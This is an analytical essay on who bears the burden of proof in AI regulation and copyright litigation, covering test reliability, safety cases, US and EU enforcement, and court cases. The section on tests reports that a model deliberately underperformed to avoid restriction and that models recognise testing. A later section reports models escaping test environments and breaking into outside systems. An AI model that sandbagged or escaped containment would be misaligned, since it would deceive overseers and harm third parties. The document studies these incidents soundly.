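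This is close to the ideal case for putting the burden on the developer. Engineers schedule the chips and accountants pay for them, so an innocent developer almost always has records that would clear it (*q* is near 1 in the economic models). These records are also harder to forge than a list of files, because cloud companies and electricity suppliers keep their own bills. The Commission's AI Office can demand a developer's records, and if the Commission learns of an unreported model, it can classify the model anyway.

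The number of training operations is only a proxy for danger. A developer can get more ability from fewer operations by training on a stronger model's answers, and an inefficient developer can use 10²⁵ operations on a mediocre model. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when better algorithms or chips make that necessary. An update can keep the threshold near the most advanced models, but it doesn't make compute a better guide to what any particular model can do.

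### When a test finds nothing

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can break into that network, but a failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or it may have held back. The testers may have written poor instructions or given it worse tools than a criminal would. A little extra training might also bring the ability out.

Suppose experts estimate a 30 percent chance that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. They have a test that detects this ability in 60 percent of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 1 percent of those that don't. A positive result raises their estimate to 96 percent, but a negative result lowers it only to 15 percent.

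Whether 15 percent is low enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model is nine times worse than restricting a safe one, the cutoff is 10 percent, as calculated earlier, so the regulator should restrict this model even though the test found nothing. If the test detected 90 percent of dangerous models, a negative result would lower the probability to 4 percent, and the regulator could allow the model.

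Running more tests helps less when they miss the same things. A second test of the same quality would reduce the 15 percent to about 7 percent if its misses were independent of the first one's, but often they won't be. Testers who don't know the right way to prompt the model will miss the ability both times.

Positive results have weaknesses too. A model may have seen the answers to a test in its training data, and a high score on questions about viruses doesn't prove that a novice could grow one with the model's help. Deciding how dangerous a high-scoring model is outside the test is therefore still partly a matter of judgement.

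Researchers have already observed a model holding back on a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models, described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 came across a document stating that a model would not be released if it did too well in chemistry. It then got some chemistry questions wrong on purpose. The same month, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts wrote under Yoshua Bengio, warned in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that this made testing before release less reliable.

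Detecting a model that deliberately underperforms is difficult. The UK AI Security Institute arranged a contest in 2025 in which one team trained some models to hide abilities and another tried to identify them, but couldn't do so reliably. Brief further training on a correct answer restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything, so improvement didn't prove that a model had hidden abilities. This training also requires access that developers have and outside testers often lack.

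Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software was doing during emissions tests, but a developer whose model underperforms may not know that it is doing so. Even if the developer hands over every test score and log in good faith, a low score could come from a weak model or from a strong one that underperformed, so forced disclosure can't show the regulator which it is. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of persuasion. The model goes unrestricted if the regulator has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to rule it out.

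### Safeguards on suspicion

Some developers have already made this choice for themselves. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it had reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in every earlier model but decided it could no longer do so for Opus 4, although it had not established that Opus 4 had the ability.

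One piece of evidence was a small trial in which volunteers drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used the model scored 63 percent on average, and those with only the internet scored 25 percent. The difference was worrying but not proof, since turning a better plan into a working weapon takes much more. The protections included software that blocks answers about such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model.

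OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. The company applied its safeguards for high biological risk, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

The companies' written policies now reflect the same problem. Google DeepMind sets early-warning levels below its danger thresholds. Since September 2025, its policy has also called for staff to review a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, before the company releases a model that has reached a threshold. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to rely less on fixed thresholds and more on regular public reports that assess a model's overall risk. It said this was partly because the tests could clear weak models quickly but gave ambiguous results for strong ones.

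A company that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger has in effect accepted the burden of persuasion. The safeguards harm some innocent users. A biologist with a legitimate question about a virus may get a refusal, which is a small example of the chilling that Kaplow describes. But safeguards do much less harm than keeping the model off the market, so it makes sense to add them on weaker evidence.

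The weakness of these policies is that the company itself decides when it has ruled out a danger, and a company with a rival a few weeks behind has a strong reason to be easily convinced. State and foreign laws have begun to require some of the same steps. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies four measures that recur in these laws: a written safety framework, public disclosure of it, an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risk. A developer could take all four and still have a 15 percent doubt about whether its model is below the danger threshold, and none of the measures determines who gets the benefit of that doubt.

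### Making developers prove safety

*Shifting the burden of proof* argues that developers should have to present evidence of safety to a government body, or to one that the government approves. The essay criticizes a view its author had encountered among people who test models, that a company may release any model in which independent testers can't find a problem.

The essay gives three main reasons for putting the burden of proof on developers. Releasing a catastrophic model would be far worse than releasing a safe one a few years late. Tests may miss dangers, particularly if models have reasons to hide them. And developers have more money, expertise and access than outside auditors do. The essay compares this approach with American drug regulation, under which the manufacturer runs the trials and waits for approval.

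The point about access is the most convincing, and it is supported by the British contest, where only further training reliably brought out hidden abilities. The drug comparison supports a milder rule than the essay may be arguing for. A drug has a stated use and dose, so a trial can measure its effects on patients like those who will take it, whereas people will use a chatbot for things nobody thought to test. American regulators also weigh a drug's benefits against its harms, as in Kaplow's example. They don't require proof of safety beyond a reasonable doubt, the level of confidence described in the essay as something researchers will, with luck, eventually reach.

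Critics reply that demanding proof would amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe. Testing alone cannot come close to certainty for a widely used model. To be 95 percent confident that something goes wrong less than once in a million conversations, a tester needs about three million realistic trial conversations without a failure. Even then, a service that handles a billion conversations a day could have up to a thousand failures daily.

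A lenient version might also be pointless. Developers could satisfy officials with thousands of pages of documents, which large companies can afford to produce and small ones can't. Or officials could accept proof of something narrow and easy, such as that the model never uses a racial slur. The incomplete chemical files under REACH show that companies can nominally meet a burden of proof for years without supplying all the required information.

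One answer is to let the standard vary with the stakes, as the earlier cutoff formula, *A* / (*A* + *B*), already does. Suppose that delaying a safe model for three months would cost society $2 billion. If the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion, the regulator should block the model whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 0.2 percent. If the worst plausible accident would cost $1 billion, the cutoff rises to 67 percent, and it would be better to allow the model's release and make the developer pay for any damage.

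The cutoff depends on the cost of the remedy as well as the size of the harm. If safeguards costing $50 million would prevent the trillion-dollar disaster without a delay, the cutoff drops from 0.2 percent to 0.005 percent. On these invented figures, Anthropic's decision in May 2025 was sensible even if the danger was remote, but the same evidence might not have justified keeping the model off the market.

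### Safety cases

A regulator needs more than test scores to know whether a risk is below 0.2 percent, and safety cases are meant to provide the rest. Britain has required them from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, following the 1988 explosion and fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform. The operator has to identify what could go wrong, explain why its precautions are enough and back each step with evidence, and the regulator can reject the argument.

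For the model with the 15 percent doubt, a short version might run like this:

1. The model probably can't help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The tests leave a 15 percent chance that it can.
2. If it can, the safeguards will probably stop it. Professional testers spent weeks trying to get around them, and the developer puts the chance that a malicious user will succeed at 5 percent.
3. A user who succeeds still needs materials, a laboratory and some skill. The developer estimates that one in ten would cause a disaster.

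Multiplying these figures gives a risk of 0.075 percent, which is under the cutoff. The developer has met its burden of proof without proving that the model lacks the ability, so requiring developers to prove safety doesn't have to amount to a ban.

The regulator would object to multiplying the two probabilities as if the steps failed independently. A model that is more capable than the tests suggested may also be better at helping users past its safeguards, so the second step is more likely to fail if the first does. If the 5 percent is raised to 30 percent for that reason, the total becomes 0.45 percent, more than twice the cutoff. A safety case is valuable largely because it exposes assumptions like this one to someone with a reason to doubt them.

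A duty to prove safety can become a formality, and it does little good unless the regulator is willing to reject a bad proof. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work on it would have revealed the fatal design flaws, but that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

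### The American proposals of autumn 2026

The argument in the United States is over who must convince whom before the government can stop a model. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to want developers to bear that burden. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that the release of frontier models should be "blocked or reversed" if they don't meet high safety standards. At the same time, Anthropic published a framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which it asked for the government to have authority to block or deter dangerous releases. According to Quartz (2026), the framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The compute threshold only determines which developers need testing and creates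 no presumption that their models are dangerous.

The draft bill differed from the framework. Politico published the confidential draft, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by petitioning a federal court. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

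Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public (*A* in the formula). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model alone (*B*).

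The model with the 15 percent doubt would probably go on sale. The department's case would rest on a test that found nothing, and the developer's lawyers would say so. The word "imminent" is a further obstacle, because an unreleased model may be months away from hurting anyone.

The government would also depend on others for its evidence. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves and take payment from the developer, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set standards for evaluators.

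Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the complaint about the burden of proof in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but conceded that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses it. He compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers.

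Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake about a frontier model might be impossible to undo. Even under the workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz wants the government to take the model down first and argue in court afterwards.

Temporarily blocking a model is a sensible response to missing evidence if the developer gets a quick hearing. A wrongly blocked developer loses some weeks of sales, and during those weeks the government can examine the model and find out whether the block was justified. But a few weeks can matter a great deal in a close race, and an administration could use even the threat of a block to punish a company it disliked. A short deadline would limit both problems, with the block lapsing unless the government persuades a judge to keep it in place.

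Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. Then, at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Judging by the account in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), they differ from the October draft on most of the points that affect proof.

| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's outline, November |
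|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies, or evaluators they license |
| What justifies a block | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Who decides | A federal judge | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| What it covers | Release or use of a model | Release, and also training and use inside the company |

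The outline would give the government much better evidence. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and evaluators working inside the company would have roughly the same access as an employee. This would help both when only the developer holds the record and when no record exists because the developer never ran the test.

It is less clear what should happen when the evaluators have examined all the evidence and still can't tell whether the risk is unacceptable. "Unacceptable risk" could require the government to show that the risk is too high, or the developer to show that it is low enough. These readings give opposite results for the model with the 15 percent doubt, so anyone drafting a bill from the outline would have to choose between them.

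For another of the principles, Amodei suggests a waiting period during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. He says Anthropic already waits 14 days. This rule would require proof that the new model was significantly more capable than its predecessor, but not that it was dangerous. Evidence of greater capability is easier to find because developers like to announce improvements, though a developer in a hurry might start to understate its progress to avoid the wait.

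None of this is close to becoming law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but one political scientist told Stanton to expect President Trump to veto whatever they pass.

Courts will continue to hear claims about harm that has already happened, and Amodei would keep that system. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei writes that complying with a new AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability, and that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under the ordinary rules, the injured person would have to prove that failure.

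## What courts and regulators have done in AI cases where proof was missing

Courts in London, Munich, New York and San Francisco have dealt with AI cases in which the accuser lacked some of the proof, and the European Union's AI Office has started demanding evidence from developers. The missing proof usually concerned a narrow fact, such as where the training happened, where the copies came from or how often a model repeats the copied work. It rarely concerned whether the developer had used the accuser's work.

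### Getty and the location of a training run

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of Getty's pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. British copyright covers only copying inside the United Kingdom, so Getty also had to prove that some of the training or development took place there, although only Stability knew where its developers and computers had been.

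Stability tried to end this part of the case early. Its chief executive said that no employee had worked on the training from the UK, and Stability said that the computing took place in two American data centres run by Amazon. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the judge, Joanna Smith, refused because some documents from the time seemed inconsistent with the chief executive's account, and because disclosure and cross-examination might produce more evidence. Getty had no access to the relevant facts, so she couldn't reasonably expect it to offer more than an inference at that stage. But she warned, in remarks quoted in Global Legal Post's *High Court allows Getty Images’ IP dispute with Stability AI*, that some of the evidence strongly supported Stability "on the balance of probabilities", meaning more likely than not.

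The trial took place in June 2025. Shortly before closing arguments, two and a half years into the case, Getty dropped the training claim, accepting that it had no evidence of training in the UK. The claim failed even though the judge had let it go to trial on an inference and Getty had witnesses to question, which is most of what an accuser without evidence could ask for.

A different burden of persuasion might not have saved Getty's training claim. If Stability had been required to prove that the training happened abroad, it could have pointed to its rented Amazon computers, which were outside the UK according to Smith (2025), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Shifting the burden of production would probably have brought that evidence out in 2023 and saved both sides considerable expense. The judge made no finding on the location because Getty had dropped the point and Stability didn't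 ask for one. In a follow-up ruling, Smith (2025), in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, dismissed the abandoned claims but wanted the order to state that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest a court had decided them.

It was much easier to show that Stability had used Getty's pictures. The documentation for the early versions of Stable Diffusion listed the source of the training data as LAION-5B, a published collection of billions of web addresses and captions. Stability admitted that one part of the collection contained about 12.3 million items from Getty's websites, and agreed not to contest that it had trained on 17 sample works. The documentation for the later XL versions no longer recorded the training data, so an accuser who had only those versions to examine would have started with much less evidence.

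Even the 12.3 million figure didn't establish how many pictures Stability had used, because Stability filtered the data before training and nobody had evidence of how well the filters worked. The judge declined to make a finding on the number, giving little weight to Getty's own count because the witness who presented it had a limited understanding of how it was produced.

Getty's trade mark claim, over generated pictures with versions of its watermarks, had a similar gap in evidence. Getty won on a few examples from the early models. It lost on two later models because it had no evidence that any user in the UK had generated a watermark with them.

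Getty's appeal is about a different claim, that Stable Diffusion is an "infringing copy" that Stability imported into the UK. The judge rejected this claim because the model doesn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures, but she gave permission to appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previews the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. If Getty wins, the location of training will matter much less, because a copyright owner could sue over importing a model if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

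After the trial, Getty said in a statement carried by BusinessCloud that it had spent millions of pounds on the case, and that even well-resourced companies struggle to protect their work without transparency rules. Getty stands to benefit from such rules, but few photographers could afford to spend that much before learning that they had sued in the wrong country.

### Nine songs in Munich

A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court came close to the opposite conclusion about whether a model contains copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics.

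OpenAI didn't dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. It argued that its models store no particular text, only patterns learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The court compared the training lyrics with the chatbot's answers and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. It held that the models had memorised them, that this counted as copying, and that OpenAI was responsible for the answers. The November 2025 judgment was open to appeal.

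GEMA could show the judges lyrics that the model had reproduced, which proved that the model held a copy. Getty, however, accepted that Stable Diffusion stores no copies of its pictures. The two courts disagreed partly about the law and partly because GEMA and Getty were able to show different things.

GEMA's method took few resources and worked without access to OpenAI's files. But the songs were hits, and the same prompts would probably return nothing from a little-known songwriter, just as the extraction experiments recovered almost nothing from obscure books. The novelist's two sentences would also make a weak case, since the Munich court relied on the length of the matching text.

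### The pirate libraries

Three authors, including Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in California in August 2024. They started from Anthropic's public acknowledgment that it had trained on a well-known dataset that included Books3. Disclosure then showed that in 2021 and 2022 Anthropic had downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, sources that no test of the model could have identified.

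The source turned out to be decisive. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, as was scanning printed copies that Anthropic had bought. He refused to extend this to the pirated copies that the company kept in a permanent library. (In American law the defendant has to prove fair use, so the authors carried the burden on copying but not on whether an excuse applied.)

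Anthropic's own records also determined who could benefit. Alsup let the authors represent a class of copyright owners whose books came from the two pirate libraries, which had catalogues identifying the files. He left out Books3, whose files were harder to identify. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works, and the court preliminarily approved the settlement in September 2025. The list of covered works is much shorter than the seven million downloads because it excludes duplicates, books without a timely American copyright registration, and some others. If the novelist's book had been on the list, she could have looked up the title and filed a claim without a statistical test or an expert.

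The payment is large because a complete record can prove many infringements at once. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, depending partly on whether the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 works, that is about $360 million to $72 billion.

Disclosure worked in this case because Anthropic still had the files and the messages about them. A company that deleted a pirate library soon after training, before it had reason to expect a lawsuit, might have escaped most of the claim, and Rule 37(e) wouldn't necessarily apply. Without a separate duty to keep records, the case gives developers a reason to delete them early.

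In 2022 OpenAI erased two datasets of books that came from Library Genesis, and authors suing the company want to know why. OpenAI first said that it had stopped using the data, then argued that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion, and OpenAI said it would appeal. Those messages could help show whether the company was doing routine cleanup or getting rid of evidence, which the deletion alone can't show.

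### Twenty million chats

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts, using prompts that ordinary people wouldn't write. How often ordinary users got the same results could affect both the fair use defence and the amount of harm, but it could be established only from OpenAI's chat logs.

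OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI objected that this meant storing the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Its duty to keep new logs ended that September.

The two sides then fought over how many chats OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed. It later wanted to search the sample and produce only the relevant chats, because more than 99.99 percent of the chats had no connection to the case. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

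Irrelevant chats are needed to work out how often ChatGPT repeats newspaper articles, so OpenAI's figure is not a good reason to withhold most of the sample. If ChatGPT repeats an article once in every million chats, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 20 examples. If the experts find none, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about one in 6.7 million. That result would help OpenAI, so the logs may provide evidence in its favor as well as against it.

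The sample can't include chats that OpenAI had erased by May 2025. Those chats may have differed from the sampled ones, because a person who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall had some reason to delete the conversation. Wang had raised this possibility.

The newspapers also depended on machines provided by OpenAI to search the training data. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their experts' work from one of them. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional, but the experts had to redo the work. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI's training was fair use.

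### What the AI Office can demand

All four accusers had to sue to see a developer's files. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can ask for such files without showing that anyone has broken a rule. The Commission has held its enforcement powers, which come mainly from three articles of the AI Act, since 2 August 2026.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it means for a developer |
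|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information needed to check compliance | It must answer by a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk | It must give access to the model, possibly including source code |
| 101 | Fine a developer that breaks the Act's rules, refuses access, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | It can lose up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

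A company with €20 billion in annual sales could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the company's side and find that the company broke the rule intentionally or negligently, so the burden of persuasion stays with the Commission.

The Commission can require a developer to disclose information and fine it for not answering. These powers don't let the Commission presume that a silent developer has broken the rule under investigation. But the maximum fine for refusing to answer is the same as the maximum for the breach itself, which removes much of the advantage of silence if the Commission is willing to impose large fines for it. A developer could still gain by giving a false answer that nobody can check.

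The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in their dealings with the office. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could be more useful than the questionnaires for finding breaches that a developer would never mention in a reply.

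### Break-ins that the companies reported

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first serious test of these powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies before its powers took effect, as ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported from Reuters on 1 August.

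Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin summarises in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). In the requests, the office followed up on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations in the EU.

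Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to the two companies to October, which seems to conflict with Mätzler's date of 24 August. The August date is firmer and refers to the first general round of requests. The requests became public in October, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the first round in a speech on 9 October and Euronews named the two companies on 14 October. The questions about the break-ins had therefore gone out by 14 October, either in the August letters or in a later set.

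Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, so at that point it had not accused either company of a breach.

The companies have a legal defence that may work even if nobody disputes the facts. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Both break-ins happened during tests, so lawyers cited by Constantin say the Act doesn't cover them. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

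The wording of the Act partly supports each side. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from their "development" as well as their sale and use, which suggests that some conduct before sale counts. The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", which could include a test that reached Hugging Face, though the phrase appears to refer to planned trials rather than a laboratory test that got out. It would also matter whether a model was already on sale when it escaped, because the exemption covers only what happens before sale.

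The developer's records should show which model escaped, when it went on sale and how the test was set up. If they don't, somebody must prove that the AI Act's research exemption applies. In EU competition law, a company that claims an exemption has to prove that it qualifies. The AI Act has no such rule for research, so who bears the burden may have to be settled in the first case.

The first companies to face proceedings may be two that reported themselves, which could lead other companies to conclude that it is safer to say nothing. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, but that duty is hard to enforce when nobody else knows what happened. A victim may notice a break-in without discovering that a model was responsible. The Commission could follow antitrust leniency programs by taking prompt disclosure into account when it sets a fine.

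### An accusation under California's law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish some of the evidence that might otherwise be missing. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and not make false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

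Within six weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February and treated it as its first model with "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own framework required special safeguards against such a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that the company had released it without them.

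OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this and had relied on indirect ones.

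The Midas Project needed no leak or court order, because it could compare the framework with the safety report that OpenAI published alongside the model. This is an advantage of compulsory publication. But the Midas Project couldn't establish whether the model had the disputed ability. That doesn't matter if its reading of the framework is right, but if OpenAI's is right, the attorney general would have to prove an ability that the developer itself can't measure directly.

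The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no court has ruled on the accusation. The dispute also shows that SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because precise promises make them easier to accuse.

### The violations nobody hears about

Each of these disputes began with a clue visible to outsiders. Stability named its dataset in its documentation, ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics and the newspaper articles, Anthropic had acknowledged using a collection that contained Books3, the two companies announced their own break-ins, and the Midas Project drew on two public documents.

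The known cases are ones that left evidence, so they can't show how many violations left none. Statisticians call this a selection problem. If 20 violations have come to light, they would look the same whether the total was 25 or 2,000. A growing number of lawsuits doesn't settle the question either. Guo (2026) reports in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2026* that owners filed new AI copyright cases that month, but this could reflect more copying, better evidence or the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay.

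The same problem makes disclosure look more effective than it may be. It succeeded against Anthropic, but authors and their lawyers are more likely to sue if they expect to find something. A developer that kept no list of files and whose model never repeats a book might not be sued. Getty's training claim is unusual because its failure is on the public record. Most people with that little evidence never file, so their cases aren't counted as wins or losses.

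Researchers could estimate some of the hidden violations if they had two separate ways of finding them. Suppose whistleblowers exposed 20 violators, random inspections of the same developers found 30, and six appeared on both lists. The inspections would have caught six of the 20 violators whistleblowers exposed, or 30 percent. If they caught the same share of all violators, there would be about 100, with about 56 still unknown. This method, which biologists use to count fish, assumes that being caught one way doesn't make a violator more likely to be caught the other way. It would also miss developers that had neither a record to inspect nor an employee willing to talk.

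## Bills that would presume a work was used to train a model

Authors who can't show that a developer used their work rarely get to court. French, European and American legislators have each proposed letting courts presume the work was used unless the developer proves otherwise. None of the three proposals is in force, so supporters and opponents can only predict their effects.

### Three triggers

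The French bill, the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), would add one article to the Intellectual Property Code. The French call it the Darcos bill, after Senator Laure Darcos, one of its sponsors. In a civil dispute, a court would presume that a developer used a protected work if there is an indication that "makes such use plausible" (Music Business Worldwide's translation). The indication can concern the AI system's development, deployment or output.

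On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling instead for a rebuttable presumption based on a developer's lack of full transparency about the protected works it uses. Under certain conditions, the developer would be presumed to have used any relevant work to train its model or answer users, according to the key passage quoted in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (Maurel, 2026), a French parliamentary report on the Darcos bill. The resolution is not binding, and the European Commission would have to propose a law before Parliament could vote on one.

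In the United States, Senator Peter Welch introduced the TRAIN Act in 2024 and again in 2025. The bill would let a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena requiring the developer to hand over copies or records that identify which of her works it used. A court would presume copying only if the developer failed to comply. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

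| | Darcos bill | European Parliament's resolution | TRAIN Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A sign that makes use plausible | The developer is not fully transparent | The developer fails to comply with a subpoena |
| Presumed fact | It used the work | It used the work, with the legal consequences of infringement | It copied the work |
| How the developer can answer | Evidence that it did not use the work, with a court expert's help if needed | Evidence to the contrary, in a form that a future law would settle | Comply and avoid the presumption, or offer evidence later that it made no copy |
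| Legal force | The Senate has passed it, but not the National Assembly | None | None unless Congress passes it |

The invented novelist has a detail from chapter nine and two nearly identical sentences. In Paris, that could well be enough to trigger the presumption. If the judge still thought at the end that a pirated copy and the fan pages were equally likely sources, she would win the point that she loses under ordinary rules. The developer's best answer would be a search of its training files that found both sentences on a fan page and no copy of the book. (The bill doesn't say whether training on a page that quotes her counts as using her work, so somebody would probably have to litigate that.)

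Under the European Parliament's approach, she wouldn't need the two sentences. She would only have to show that the developer's disclosure was incomplete, and every other author could show the same. Suppose a million novels are still in copyright, and a developer trained on 200,000 of them and published an incomplete list. A presumption that covered all the novels would be wrong about 800,000 of them. The words "under certain conditions" leave room for a narrower presumption, such as one limited to the kinds of work that the developer failed to describe.

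In an American court, the novelist would swear that she believes her book was used to train the model and get a subpoena for the developer's records. If the records include her book, she has direct proof and doesn't need a presumption. If they are complete and don't include it, the developer is probably innocent, and she has found this out at little expense.

If the developer ignores the novelist, the presumption may be weaker than it sounds. The TRAIN Act makes it rebuttable but gives no further detail, so under Rule 301 it would shift only the burden of production, and an engineer's credible testimony could leave her having to prove without the presumption that her work was used. The bill also doesn't require developers to keep records. If a developer replies that it never made any, a court would have to decide whether that counts as failing to comply. If it doesn't, a developer with no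 records would be better off than one that kept them.

### What the French presumption would leave open

Before the Senate voted, its president asked the Conseil d'État, which advises on legislation and is France's highest administrative court, to examine the bill. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), dated 19 March, found no obstacle in constitutional or European law. EU law lets member states decide how people prove their claims in court, and the bill changes only that.

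The opinion stresses that the court would presume use, not infringement. The sponsors agreed to change their original word, "exploited", to "used" because exploitation touches on the right of reproduction, which only the EU can define. So the novelist could benefit from the presumption and still lose her case. EU law allows developers to copy works for text and data mining, a kind of automated analysis, if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't reserved her rights. The judge would decide whether that exception applies.

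The presumption would establish that the developer used the novelist's book, but not where it got the copy. She suspects the copy was pirated, and the source of the books was decisive in the American case against Anthropic. The developer's own defence may help her somewhat, because a party that relies on an exception normally has to show that it applies. A developer that denies having had the book will struggle to prove that it obtained the book lawfully.

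A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exception covers training a chatbot on press articles, and Maurel expected a ruling in early 2027. If the Court decides that it does, a presumption of use will mainly help authors who had reserved their rights or whose work came from a pirate site.

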